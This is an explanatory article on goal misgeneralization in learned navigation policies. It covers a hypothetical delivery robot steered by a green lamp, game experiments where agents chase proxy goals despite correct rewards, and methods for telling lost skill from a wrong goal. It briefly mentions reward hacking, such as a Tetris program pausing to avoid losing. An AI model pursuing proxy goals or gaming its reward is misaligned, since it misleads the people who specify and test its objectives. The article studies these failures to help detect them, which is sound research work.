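# Spurious cues in learned navigation policies, and testing capability and goal separately before approval

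## What is a spurious cue in navigation?

In machine learning, a spurious cue is a feature that predicted the right action or destination during training but does not determine it. A navigation system may learn to rely on a sign, a wall colour, a lamp or a fixed spot on the map because the real destination was always next to it. Nobody notices this while the cue and the destination stay together, but when they are separated, the system can travel competently to the wrong place.

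A policy is the learned function that turns what a vehicle, robot or simulated agent observes into its next action, and it picks up the cue during training. Engineers train policies mainly in two ways. In reinforcement learning, the policy acts by trial and error, and a training algorithm adjusts it to collect more of a numerical reward. In imitation learning, the algorithm adjusts the policy until its actions match the recorded actions of an expert, such as a human driver. Both methods cover a limited set of situations, and the policy later meets others. The difference between the two sets is called a distribution shift, and examples include new weather or a repainted corridor. The shifts that matter here separate a cue from the thing it used to accompany.

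### The green lamp

In a hypothetical example, a company trains a delivery robot by reinforcement learning in forty office buildings. Each job names a door, such as 214, and the robot earns a reward of 1 if it stops at that door in time and 0 otherwise. In all forty buildings, a green lamp happens to shine over the correct door. By the end of training, the robot succeeds on 98% of its jobs. The company then sends it to a forty-first building, where the parcel belongs at 214 but the lamp shines over 209.

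The robot may roll past the lamp and stop at 214. Its behaviour then fits the intended goal of reaching the named door, which is what the designers trained the policy to achieve.

It may also drive well, steering smoothly round a cleaning trolley and taking the shortest corridor, but park at 209. It behaves as if its goal were to reach the lamp. This is a proxy goal, a different goal that calls for nearly the same behaviour in training. Researchers call this failure goal misgeneralization, in which the policy keeps its skill after a distribution shift but acts as if it pursued a proxy goal.

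The robot might instead turn in circles in the lobby and reach neither door. This is a capability failure, in which the policy loses the ability to navigate and the robot crashes, gets stuck or wanders.

Unlike the forty training buildings, the forty-first is a conflict case, a situation in which following the cue and pursuing the intended goal require different behaviour.

The word "goal" here describes behaviour. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, attribute a goal to a model when it performs some task well in a given setting, whether or not it represents the goal internally or desires to reach it.

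Their running example is similar to the lamp example, with a partner bot in place of the lamp. A simulated agent must visit coloured spheres in an order that it does not know at the start, and it earns a reward for each correct visit. During training, the partner, called the "expert", visits the spheres in the correct order, and the agent learns to follow it. When the researchers flipped the agent's view vertically, the agent got stuck near the top of the map, which is a capability failure. When they replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that visits the spheres in a wrong order, the agent still found its way through the obstacles, but it kept following the partner and collected one penalty after another, even though it could observe the reward. The designers would have wanted it to stop following the partner after the first penalty and explore. The researchers describe the case as found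 "in the wild", because nobody had built the agent to fail.

*Language-Based Augmentation to Address Shortcut Learning in Object-Goal Navigation* (2024) describes simulated household robots trained in environments whose appearance was deliberately tied to the target. The robots had to find an object, such as a fridge, but learned to search for the wall colour of the room where that object belonged. The best-known demonstration comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022), in which an agent in a platform game runs to the end of the level and ignores the coin it was supposed to collect.

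The parcel goes astray in both kinds of failure, but one reason to separate them is that they need different repairs. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers a policy that plans with a learned model of how the world responds to its actions. A better model would probably reduce capability failures. But if the policy misjudges what is worth reaching, a better model could make matters worse, because the policy would plan more competently towards the wrong place. In the lamp example, a better map and a better obstacle detector would get the robot to 209 sooner.

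Severity is the other reason, though the case for it is weaker than the literature suggests. Langosco and colleagues argue that a capable agent with a wrong goal can bring about arbitrarily bad states, while incompetence only causes accidents. The spheres example supports this, because following the anti-expert earned a heavily negative score, while random movement would usually have earned 0 or 1. For a two-tonne vehicle, however, an accident caused by incompetence may be the worst possible outcome, while arriving calmly at the wrong address may be only a nuisance. The safer general claim is that a wrong goal is harder to spot, because the driving looks fine.

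### Why success in training does not reveal the goal

In every training job, the door named in the job is also the door under the lamp. Suppose two policies drive equally well, but one heads for the named door and the other heads for the door under the lamp. On every training job, they take the same routes, make the same mistakes and earn the same reward, so an algorithm that adjusts policies by their reward won't favor either one.

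The same holds for an engineer who reads the results. Suppose a policy of going to the named door and a policy of going to the lamp would each succeed on a job with probability 0.98. Ten thousand successes then multiply the odds between the two policies by (0.98/0.98) to the power of ten thousand, which is 1. The engineer has learned a great deal about the robot's skill, but nothing about which policy it follows. Testing in new buildings doesn't help if the lamp still hangs over the right door. Testing in one building where the lamp hangs elsewhere would give the engineer more evidence about which policy the robot follows than all ten thousand jobs did.

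*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) defines this by calling a training situation "non-distinguishing" if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal. Such a situation never produces a training signal against pursuing the proxy goal optimally. In a "distinguishing" situation, which corresponds to a conflict case, at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is not optimal for the true goal.

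*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026), a paper mainly about getting AI systems to report their beliefs honestly, proves a more general result. It uses the term "goal-environment ambiguity" for a training environment in which two objectives have the same set of optimal policies under every condition available in training. Suppose that the environment is ambiguous in this way, that pursuing the second objective gives very poor results on the first under some new condition, and that the training method may return any policy that is fully capable under the training conditions. The method may then return a policy that misgeneralizes. The proof doesn't show how likely this is. It also depends on the last assumption, whereas a real training algorithm tends to produce some equally good policies rather than others, and might favour the door number or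 the lamp.

Agents seem to have consistent preferences even in choices their training reward did not cover. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to reach objects of a given colour and shape in small mazes, then placed them in mazes with two objects and recorded which one they reached first. The training reward had never dealt with most of these choices. Even so, a single score per object, fitted to part of an agent's choices, correctly predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of the held-back pairs. Consistent behaviour is therefore no evidence that an agent is pursuing the designers' goal, since it can appear where training gave the agent no reason to prefer either option.

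Imitation learning has the same gap. If the expert always drives to the door under the lamp because that is the right door, the recordings fit "go to the right door" and "go to the lamp" equally well. The cue and the goal don't have to coincide every time. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes an experiment in which a robot arm learned from demonstrations to take a book from a shelf. It had to pull the book out vertically or horizontally, depending on whether another book lay on top. Both motions were equally common in the demonstrations, but each occurred more often with one background colour. When tested against the white background, which had appeared more often with horizontal pulling, the policy succeeded in only 44% of trials. It often pulled horizontally even though there was a book on top, which then fell. Success rose to 84% after the researchers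 traced the demonstrations behind the failures and rebalanced the data. The task wasn't navigation, but the policy was still following a spurious cue, because it relied on the background colour when it should have relied on the position of the books.

### Shortcut learning and underspecification

Two earlier ideas lie behind this account, and both grew up largely outside navigation.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that perform well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging conditions. In a toy experiment, a simple neural network learned to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement but fell to random guessing when position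 no longer predicted the shape. At least three rules would have solved the original task: go by shape, count the white pixels (the moons were smaller), or go by position. No test drawn from the same distribution as the training pictures can distinguish these rules. As a remedy, the paper discusses testing on systematically different data, including "cue conflict" images that combine conflicting features, such as one animal's shape with another's texture. A conflict case in navigation applies the same method to destinations.

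The paper also includes an anecdote, from personal communication, about rats that found their way through a maze by the smell of the paint. They had seemed to be using subtle differences in colour, which was surprising because rats have poor colour vision.

*Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization* (2025) divides an observation into a core feature u, which should determine the action, and a shortcut feature v. A policy free of the shortcut satisfies P(a | u, v) = P(a | u), meaning that once u is known, v does not affect the probability of any action a. For the delivery robot, u includes the door numbers and v is the lamp, so moving only the lamp should not change where the robot goes. Data in which u and v always change together cannot show whether a policy satisfies the equation.

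Whether a feature is spurious depends on the task. If the company's instruction had been "deliver to the door with the green light", the lamp would be the relevant feature and the number a distraction. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, illustrates this with pictures of birds and their habitats, and distinguishes two origins of such correlations. Some exist in the world, as when water birds appear more often on water. Others come from how people gathered the data, as when only the water bird photographs carry a photographer's signature. The lamp could be either. If the forty buildings were an odd sample, a broader choice of buildings would break the link, but if property managers everywhere light the delivery door, a larger random sample would mostly repeat the same pattern. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) states that, for robot policies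 in general, more data reduces the problem only when it introduces the relevant variation.

The other earlier idea is underspecification. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. They distinguish this from a structural conflict, in which a predictor must use the spurious feature to get the best possible score in training. Their example of such a conflict is a skin cancer classifier that relied on surgical ink around suspicious lesions. The ink reflected the doctor's judgement, which may have drawn on information missing from the image, so ignoring the ink would have reduced accuracy.

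The lamp robot, as described, is underspecified because the door number is sufficient and the lamp adds nothing. If dim corridors often made the numbers unreadable, the conflict would be structural, because a robot that used the lamp would earn more reward in training than one that did not.

Repeated training runs should show the same defect under a structural conflict, but may differ under underspecification. In image recognition, language and medicine, D'Amour and colleagues found that changes as small as a different random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of a run, altered behaviour on targeted stress tests while ordinary test scores stayed level. In the games studied by Langosco and colleagues, however, the wrong goal appeared consistently across seeds, although they too regard their environments as underspecified. Underspecification explains why a policy could learn a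 wrong goal, but which goal it learns depends on what is easier for the algorithm and network to learn.

When an image classifier mislabels a cow on a beach, it gives one wrong answer, and it is hard to tell whether its skill or its goal was at fault. A moving robot produces a whole route, so an observer can judge how well it drove separately from where it went. For this reason, Abdel Sadek and colleagues treat goal misgeneralization as a relative of shortcut learning in which the shortcut is a reward function, something the policy appears to be working towards.

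### A wrong goal under a right reward

A robot that parks under lamps is pursuing a proxy goal that nobody wrote down, though its behaviour can look like the result of careless reward design. In reward misspecification, the designers write a reward that does not capture what they want, and the policy does well by it. For example, one program trained to play Tetris learned to pause the game so that it would never lose. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) summarises the related term "reward hacking" as an agent performing well on a proxy reward and poorly on the true one. Someone has to write that proxy reward, so the term does not describe the robot's learned goal of reaching the lamp.

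Langosco and colleagues distinguish misspecification from goal misgeneralization by how the unintended behaviour scores on the reward as written. It scores highly under misspecification but poorly under goal misgeneralization, where the policy is pursuing something else. The delivery company's reward pays 1 for stopping at the named door, so the robot earns 0 for stopping at 209. The formula was correct in all forty-one buildings, and refining it would not have changed what the robot learned in the first forty.

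*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that both faults can occur together. Suppose the company had saved money by using a camera to confirm each arrival, and the camera only checked for green light. The robot at 209 would earn a full reward for a failed delivery. Even training in buildings with misplaced lamps would then teach it to go to the lamp.

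## What do trained agents do when the cue and the goal are moved apart?

Most of the evidence comes from simple video games, because researchers can move the cue in a game without changing anything else. Langosco and colleagues used Procgen, a collection of arcade-style games in which a program generates a new layout for every level. To succeed, an agent has to learn to jump, dodge enemies or find its way through a maze it has never seen, rather than memorize a sequence of moves.

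The agent received the screen as a 64 by 64 pixel colour image and chose each move with a neural network that kept no memory of earlier images. It trained on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps with proximal policy optimization, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. The researchers then tested it, without further training, on levels where they had moved or replaced the objects.

### The coin at the end of the level

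In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. It gets a reward of 10 for touching the coin, which ends the level, and no other reward. In training, Langosco and colleagues always put the coin at the far right, next to a wall. In the test, they put it at a random spot that the agent could reach.

The agent generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level. It still coped with the enemies and obstacles, so moving the coin had not damaged its skill. In a talk on the same work, Langosco and colleagues distinguished this from a capability failure in the same game, which they produced by changing the contrast of the agent's input images.

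The experiment rules out two simple explanations. The reward didn't cause the failure, because the agent received it only for getting the coin. A shortage of training levels didn't cause it either, since the agent had learned from 100,000 of them and could handle new ones. Those levels varied in almost every other way, but the coin was always at the end. Placing the coin elsewhere in even a small share of training levels greatly reduced the failure.

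The experiment alone doesn't show what the agent was heading for, because "move right" and "go to the wall" both fit the training levels. The researchers settled on "move right" only after they tested the agent with a wall it could pass through.

Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different learning algorithm and a network that could remember earlier images, and averaged the results over ten training runs. Their agents also ran to the end of the level and typically ignored a coin in the middle. The failure therefore isn't specific to one algorithm, and it doesn't depend on the agent forgetting a coin it has just passed.

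### Coins collected by accident

An agent that ignores the coin will still collect it quite often, because CoinRun levels run from left to right and the coin may lie directly in the agent's path. The agent only has to touch the coin, whereas the delivery robot in the lamp example has to stop at the right door and can't succeed just by passing it.

Langosco and colleagues calculated how often an agent would hit an invisible coin. The agent can't steer towards something it can't see, so every hit is an accident, and the hit rate is what we would expect from an agent that ignores the coin. Only a higher rate is evidence that the agent is seeking the coin.

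Two teams made this comparison and got slightly different results. In the experiments by Langosco and colleagues, agents that had always found the coin at the end of the level showed the failure somewhat less often than the invisible-coin baseline, so the coin apparently still had some influence on them. Shah and colleagues found that their agent earned nearly the same reward whether or not the coin was visible, which suggests that the coin had no influence on it. The difference may be due to the teams' different networks and algorithms.

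Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, trained a standard agent by the same recipe and tested it on 50,000 levels with a randomly placed coin. The agent collected the coin in 59.13% of them. A program that chose at random among moving right, jumping right and moving down to the right collected it in 55.50%, so the agent's score is only weak evidence that it was pursuing the coin.

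The random program is a cruder baseline than an invisible coin because it has no skill. A trained agent that ignored coins would still avoid monsters and lava better, so it would get further and bump into more coins. With 50,000 levels, the gap of 3.63 percentage points is too large to be sampling noise, but better survival could explain all of it. Armstrong and colleagues give this explanation and support it by describing the agent's behavior. In one level, the agent reached the right-hand wall and kept jumping against it while the coin was in plain view behind the agent. A level lasts until the agent touches the coin, hits an obstacle or uses up 1,000 time steps, so the agent had time to turn back.

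The same team also used a proprietary method to retrain an agent to value the coin, and it scored 71.70%. Several of the authors have an interest in the method's success, so the figure needs independent confirmation. If the figure is roughly right, the useful range of this test runs from about 55% to somewhere above 70%, and 59% is close to the bottom.

### The cheese in the corner

Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a piece of cheese that always lay in the upper right corner of a maze. When they put the cheese in a random place, the agent ignored it and found its way to the upper right corner. A habit of pressing "right" might explain the CoinRun agent's behavior, but it is a much less plausible explanation in a maze, where the way to any corner may lead through detours in every direction.

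The researchers also varied how closely the cheese's location was tied to the corner. In each training run, they placed the cheese at random within a square region at the corner, and they varied the region's width from 1 to 16 maze squares across runs. Agents trained with larger regions did better when the cheese could be anywhere. But agents still relied on the corner unless the region was quite large, which somewhat surprised the researchers. A policy can therefore come to rely on a cue that only roughly indicates where the goal is.

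Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied one of these trained networks more closely. In its training mazes, the cheese was always within the top right five-by-five squares. They ran the agent through more than 5,000 mazes in which the cheese was outside that area and the routes to the cheese and the corner diverged, so the agent had to choose between them.

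The agent reached the cheese, as its designers wanted, in 71.4% of the mazes where the cue and the goal were apart. In the others, it often headed for the corner and sometimes reached neither place. Its choices weren't random. A simple statistical model using three distances, such as how far the cheese was from the fork in the route, predicted whether the agent would reach the cheese with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that it would. The straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese helped predict the choice even after the researchers allowed for the number of steps along the path. They concluded that seeing the cheese nearby triggered the agent's pursuit of it.

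This makes it harder to classify a policy's goal as simply right or wrong. If an engineer had tested this agent only with cheese close to the fork, it might have passed. With cheese far from both the fork and the corner, it would have looked much worse. A single conflict case can reveal a proxy goal, but passing one does not show that the policy has no proxy goal.

Mini and colleagues also looked inside the network and found eleven channels about halfway through it in which high values marked the position of the cheese. Each channel is a grid of numbers corresponding roughly to the layout of the maze. When the researchers set a single number in one of these grids to a high value, the agent often went towards the matching spot in the maze and ignored the real cheese. The intervention didn't work for every spot, and moving the actual cheese had a stronger effect. Still, the network had learned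 to represent where the cheese was, so a simple failure to recognize cheese outside its usual corner probably doesn't explain the agent's behaviour.

### Collecting what is no longer needed

Coins and corners coincided in training only because the designers arranged it. A proxy goal can also develop from something the agent actually needs.

Langosco and colleagues tested this in a game called Keys and Chests. The agent moves through a maze, picks up keys and uses one key to open each chest. It earns a reward for each chest it opens and nothing for collecting keys. The training mazes held twice as many chests as keys, so nearly every key was worth fetching. The test mazes had the reverse ratio.

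In the test, the agent collected all the keys before it opened the last chest, although it could use only half of them. The extra trips earned nothing and delayed the reward. The screen displays the collected keys in its top right corner, and the agent sometimes spent the rest of the episode trying to reach those pictures.

The researchers describe the learned goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. That strategy earned a high reward in training, and the agent encountered keys more often than it was rewarded for chests, which may have made keys easier to learn about. The consequences were milder than in CoinRun because much of the harm was wasted time. But the experiment shows that a proxy goal can be a necessary step towards the intended goal, rather than an accidental feature of the environment. The agent continued to collect keys after they had become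 useless.

Shah and colleagues got a similar result in a game without changing its layout. The agent moves on a grid, gaining a point for each apple and losing one whenever a monster catches it. It can also pick up shields, each of which destroys one monster on contact. One agent trained in 25-step episodes, during which monsters were almost always around and shields were valuable. The researchers then ran it for 200 steps.

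By that time the agent had often destroyed all the monsters, but it kept collecting shields and gathered fewer apples than an agent trained in 200-step episodes. The failure was again partial, because the agent did shift some effort to apples. The agent had created the conflict case itself by destroying the monsters and then running for longer than it had in training. No one had moved an object or changed the rules of the game.

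### Following a partner

In the spheres experiment, the cue was another agent, an expert partner. Shah and colleagues used a 32-by-32-metre world with randomly generated obstacles and five target locations. In training, the partner sometimes disappeared partway through an episode, so the agent also learned to repeat the order of visits from memory. The agent earned rewards only for its own visits, whatever the partner did.

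During testing, the researchers kept the partner in the world throughout, and in some runs they replaced the expert with the anti-expert or a bot that moved at random. They ran 100 tests with each partner, including those in which the agent followed the anti-expert and got a heavily negative score.

The agent had more information than the one in CoinRun. It could observe its penalties and remember what had happened earlier in the episode, which in principle was enough to discover that the partner was leading it wrongly. But in training, following the partner had always been a good way to find the order, so the agent had never needed to learn that a penalty could be a reason to stop following, and the extra information was of little use to it.

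The agent was also trained on a separate task, predicting the partner's position relative to its own. This task did not reward following, but it may have made the partner unusually prominent to the network. The case is therefore slightly weaker as evidence about rewards, because the reward, though correct, was not the only thing that shaped the policy.

### Colour or shape?

In another maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues placed objects at random so that their position gave the agent no advantage. During training, the agent earned its reward by reaching a yellow diagonal line. In the test mazes, the researchers replaced the line with a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, so the agent had to choose between the familiar colour and the familiar shape.

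The agent chose the yellow gem over the red line 89% of the time (n = 102). The researchers left out trials in which it had to cross the line to reach the gem, since these would have had the same problem of accidental contact as CoinRun. The agent pursued the wrong goal if its designers wanted it to collect lines, but it did its job if they wanted it to collect yellow things. Nothing in the training mazes distinguished these two goals.

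The main follow-up study casts doubt on the idea that such agents care more about colour than shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, first found a flaw in the original test. The game shrinks each image from 512 by 512 pixels to 64 by 64 before passing it to the agent, so an object in a large maze may be reduced to a few pixels or disappear. In a sample of 100 levels, the line vanished in about half and the gem in only about 20%.

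To estimate roughly how much this could matter, suppose the two objects vanish independently, and an agent with no preference goes to whichever object it can see, choosing at random when it sees both or neither. It would still take the gem about 65% of the time. The observed 89% is well above that, so the agent probably does prefer the gem, but the 89% is weaker evidence of this than it first appears. Ramanauskas and Şimşek call the original result relatively weak.

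They then built a simpler version of the game, with five-by-five mazes, no dead ends and objects in pure colours that stayed visible after shrinking. A training run took about 40 minutes on a graphics processor, compared with about 40 hours for the original. This let them train more than 1,000 agents and evaluate them over more than 10 million episodes. Within each experiment, they changed only the random seed, which set the network's starting values and the training mazes.

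The researchers measured skill and preference separately. For skill, they counted the steps an agent took to reach either object, about 4 for a trained agent and 96 for one moving at random. For preference, they recorded which object it reached first. They also placed an invisible object in the maze and found that an agent on its way to a line stepped on it about 20% of the time, so they counted reaching one object first in 80% of episodes as a full preference for it.

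In the first experiment, 100 agents learned to reach a yellow line and then chose between a red line and a yellow gem. Most strongly preferred the gem, as in the original study, but several equally skilled agents had no preference. When the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many agents went for the line and others for the gem, and most still navigated well. Training that differed only in the seed had produced equally competent agents that headed for different objects.

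The way computers store colour seems to explain this behaviour. An image reaches the network as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Yellow is a mixture of red and green, so a yellow line on a black background shows up in both of those grids. An agent can learn to find the line in either grid, and the reward is the same either way. If the agent relies on the green grid, a green line looks exactly like the yellow line from training. If it relies on the red grid, the green line is invisible and the yellow gem is the only object it can see. The agent's apparent preference for shape may therefore be an arbitrary choice of colour grid.

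The evidence for this account is good but incomplete. Ramanauskas and Şimşek reasoned that agents with a strong preference for a green line over a red one should also prefer the yellow gem to the red line. The two preferences were related, but the relationship accounted for only 56% of the variation between agents. In another experiment, 100 agents learned to reach a red line on a black background, which appears in just one grid. When offered a yellow line and a red gem, the agents split about evenly. The researchers had expected no goal misgeneralization and could not explain the result.

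Of 512 agents that had learned to reach a white line, only one was highly skilled and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. An engineer who trained and tested a few dozen agents would probably never have seen one like it.

In more recent work, Brown and Young found the opposite preference between colour and shape. Across 276 pairs of objects, shape generally influenced their maze agents' choices more than colour did, and the cross had the strongest effect of all the shapes. They attribute this to the type of image-processing network they used, but Langosco and colleagues used the same general type. The two studies differed in their mazes, image sizes and colours, and any of these could explain the different results. Neither study therefore supports a general rule about which feature an agent will follow.

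Brown and Young also found that earlier training affects what agents prefer. Of the 108 agents they trained without distracting objects, 96 had first learned to reach one object and were then retrained with another as the goal. These agents kept some preference for the first object's features, even when the second object had none of them. When the two objects shared a feature, such as the colour red, the agents learned to value that feature more and the new shape less. Retraining a policy on the right goal may therefore leave part of an old goal in place. Brown and Young used only one seed per agent, which is a limitation given the disagreements that Ramanauskas and Şimşek found, but the patterns held across many combinations of objects.

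### From small mazes to vehicles

These experiments show that a learned policy can keep its navigational skill but pursue the wrong goal, even when its reward is correct and its training levels are varied. The evidence is convincing because the researchers controlled the cue and could change it without changing anything else. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also found this failure in randomly generated grid-worlds, using a standard training method that randomly varies the environment.

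Langosco and colleagues argue that the conditions for the failure are also common outside games. Training must be varied enough to produce robust skill, and a proxy goal must coincide with the intended one in training but diverge from it later. Driving easily meets the first condition and very probably meets the second, since many things on the road usually occur together. But these conditions only make the failure possible, and games give little guidance about which goal a vehicle's network would learn more easily.

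These experiments give even less guidance about how often the failure would happen. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they deliberately designed many of their examples to show the failure, so the examples say little about how likely it is in practice. The same applies to a game that puts the coin in the same place 100,000 times. Shah and colleagues suggest a more informative study that would vary features that stayed fixed during training and count what fraction of them lead to a wrong goal. For vehicles, that count would be more useful than another striking example.

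The maze agents choose between four directions and see an image smaller than a thumbnail, while a vehicle steers continuously among other road users. The vehicle's policy has often learned from recordings of human drivers rather than from a reward. It usually receives its route from a map, so a misleading colour is unlikely to send it to the wrong destination. A wrong response to a local cue is more plausible. The nearest parallel to the sphere experiment would be a policy that follows the car ahead through a junction when it should have stopped.

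Ramanauskas and Şimşek ask whether a self-driving car might behave differently in an area where school buses are red instead of yellow. They also propose testing how driving models perceive red, yellow and green lights on a black background. But they caution that their findings may apply only to toy problems, because real images rarely contain pure colours that appear in just one or two of the grids.

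Their result about seeds may matter more for vehicles than their findings about colour. If two training runs with the same data and procedure but different random seeds can produce equally skilled policies with different goals, a test of one policy is weak evidence about the next one a manufacturer trains. No one has shown this for the goals of a driving policy, but D'Amour and colleagues found seed effects in image and language models, so it is risky to assume that driving policies are unaffected.

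## How can a retained capability be told from a wrong goal?

When the delivery robot stops at 209 instead of 214, its reward shows that it failed, but not how. An observer has to judge from the route whether the robot was heading for 209 or merely ended up there. Langosco and colleagues turn this judgement into a calculation that compares how probable the route would be if the policy were pursuing some goal with how probable it would be if the policy were only reacting to its surroundings by a fixed rule.

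### Agents and devices

The comparison comes from *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018), which starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's observation that people predict some things from their mechanism and others from their purpose. Physics predicts a falling stone's curved path directly, without supposing that the stone wants to reach the ground. The mechanism of a strong Go program is a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, so it is far simpler to say that the program is trying to win. A thermostat is on the border, because "start heating when it is too cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. The paper describes a device by how it maps inputs to outputs, and an agent by what it optimizes.

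Langosco and colleagues express the two descriptions as probabilities:

p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p_agt(τ | R) × η_agt(R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p_dev(τ | d) × η_dev(d)

The trajectory τ (tau) is the record of what the policy did from the start of a run to its end. In the first formula, R is a reward function representing one candidate goal, such as reaching a particular square. The term p_agt(τ | R) is the probability that a policy pursuing R would produce this trajectory. The prior, η_agt(R), is the weight that the observer gives to R before seeing the policy move. The sign Σ_R means that the products of these two terms are added up over all the candidate goals. The total, p_agt(τ), called the agent mixture, is the probability of the trajectory averaged over those goals.

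The second formula gives the device mixture in the same way. Here d is one fixed policy, p_dev(τ | d) is the probability that d produces the trajectory τ, and η_dev(d) is the prior weight of d.

Under this definition, a policy shows goal misgeneralization if it earns a low reward in the test environment and p_agt(τ) exceeds p_dev(τ) on average over its trajectories there. Both conditions are necessary, since a robot that drives straight to the correct door also acts as an agent but earns a high reward. The observer can then rank each candidate goal R by p_agt(τ | R) × η_agt(R), which is proportional to the probability of R given the trajectory.

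The formulas require an assumption about how a policy pursuing R would behave. If it were assumed never to make mistakes, a single wrong turn would rule out R as the goal. Langosco and colleagues therefore assume that such a policy takes one of the best actions with probability 1 − ε and some other action with probability ε, and they average over all values of ε from 0 to 1. They give devices the same allowance for error.

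Under the formula that Orseau and colleagues derive for this average, a policy can make several poor moves and its trajectory will still be far more probable than chance. Suppose a policy makes 20 moves on a grid, with four possible moves each time and only one that is best for reaching R. If it always makes the best move, the trajectory has a probability of 1/21 under R, compared with about one in a trillion if moves were chosen at random. If 5 of the 20 moves are not the best ones, the probability under R falls to about one in 79 million, still far above chance. In one of their examples, a system took 66 steps to reach a balloon only 36 steps away, and the calculation still favoured an agent.

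### The gridworld calculation

Langosco and colleagues tested the definition on a grid of 20 by 20 squares. They scripted four kinds of behaviour, so they knew the right answer in each case. Their candidate goals were all the accessible squares plus the run's actual goal, with equal weights. A device could react only to the kind of square directly ahead, which might be empty, a wall, the start or the goal.

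| Scripted behaviour | −log p_agt(τ) | −log p_dev(τ) | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the goal in its training position | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the old position after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Wanders from an unfamiliar start | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Goes to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The probabilities are tiny, so the table gives their negative logarithms, and a smaller number means a more probable trajectory. If the observer considers agents and devices equally likely at the start, Bayes' rule gives

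P(agent | τ) = p_agt(τ) / (p_agt(τ) + p_dev(τ)).

For the policy that goes to the old position, the two logarithms differ by 30 − 14.1 = 15.9. Orseau and colleagues use natural logarithms, so the odds in favour of an agent are e^15.9, or about 8 million to 1. The policy also earns a low reward, so it meets both conditions for goal misgeneralization.

For the wandering policy, the difference of 72 − 69 = 3 favours a device. The odds are e^3, or about 20 to 1, so the probability of an agent is about 0.047. The published figure is 0.0674, which corresponds to a difference of about 2.63. Rounding 72 and 69 to whole numbers could explain the discrepancy, and the policy counts as a device with either figure.

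However, the wandering policy is a device only in a weak sense. Its script is to move at random for 50 steps unless it meets a path it has memorized. Fifty random choices among four directions have a negative log probability of 69.3, so the device mixture predicts the wandering no better than chance. Orseau and colleagues got a similar result for 100 random moves, which scored 141.6 as a device and 144.1 as an agent. By contrast, a system running in circles for 25 steps scored 18.0 as a device and 37.5 as an agent. An observer should therefore compare both scores with the score expected from random movement, as well as with each other. If both are close to that score, neither description explains the behaviour.

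The calculation shows that the formulas can separate clear cases, but not that they work on a trained network. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that a useful prior over goals is hard to choose and that the sums quickly become intractable in large environments. They computed the mixtures only for the gridworld, so their classification of the CoinRun agent is based on watching it play.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues use a simpler check that needs no mixtures. They first confirm that a policy performs well on levels where the proxy goal and the intended goal agree. Then they score the policy by the proxy goal, which they never use in training, on levels where the goals differ. A policy that does badly by the intended goal but well by the proxy has kept its skill. The check works only if the researchers can specify the proxy, which was difficult in their version of Keys and Chests. There they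 instead counted the keys an agent carried and treated more than three as a sign of excessive collecting, since the agent could reach at most three chests.

### Hard cases for the definition

Langosco and colleagues suggest that an agent trained with a coin in a fixed place might not recognize the coin elsewhere, and might travel competently to the old place. This would be goal misgeneralization under their definition, because the agent acts as if it has a goal but earns little reward. Shah and colleagues also require that the model still have the capabilities it needs to achieve the intended goal. If recognizing the coin is one of those capabilities, an agent that can't recognize it has a capability failure, even if it still jumps and dodges well.

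A similar problem arose in the colour and shape experiment. Shrinking the image erased the line in about half of the levels that Ramanauskas and Şimşek sampled, so an agent that went to the gem in those levels could not have seen the line. The condition set by Shah and colleagues is more useful to an engineer, because it separates a policy that needs better perception from one that needs a different goal. But it is also harder to apply, and they admit that a capability is difficult to define in a neural network. One option is to measure the capability first, in a separate task, and then compare the agent's behaviour with the best that this capability allows. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, describe a proposal of this kind by Everitt and colleagues.

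A policy may also have a habit but no goal. Orseau and colleagues describe a system that moves straight ahead and turns whenever it meets a wall. A rule about the next square predicts its route much better than a goal does, though an onlooker might say that it wants to avoid walls. The system scores 20.1 as a device and 45.6 as an agent, and lower scores mean better predictions. If a robot with this habit happened to stop at 209, its failure would not be goal misgeneralization.

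This result depends on which habits the observer allows. The gridworld devices see one square and can't plan, so the agent description easily predicts better than they do. If a device could be any computer program, it could contain a complete route planner and predict an agent's moves as well as the agent description does. Orseau and colleagues point out that the only added penalty would be for the planner's length, and this penalty stays the same however long the observer watches. A trained network without memory is itself a fixed mapping from images to actions, so the useful question is whether a short list of reactions predicts its behaviour as well as a goal does. To find out, a tester can block the usual route. A robot with a destination will look for a detour, while one that has only learned a series of turns will get stuck.

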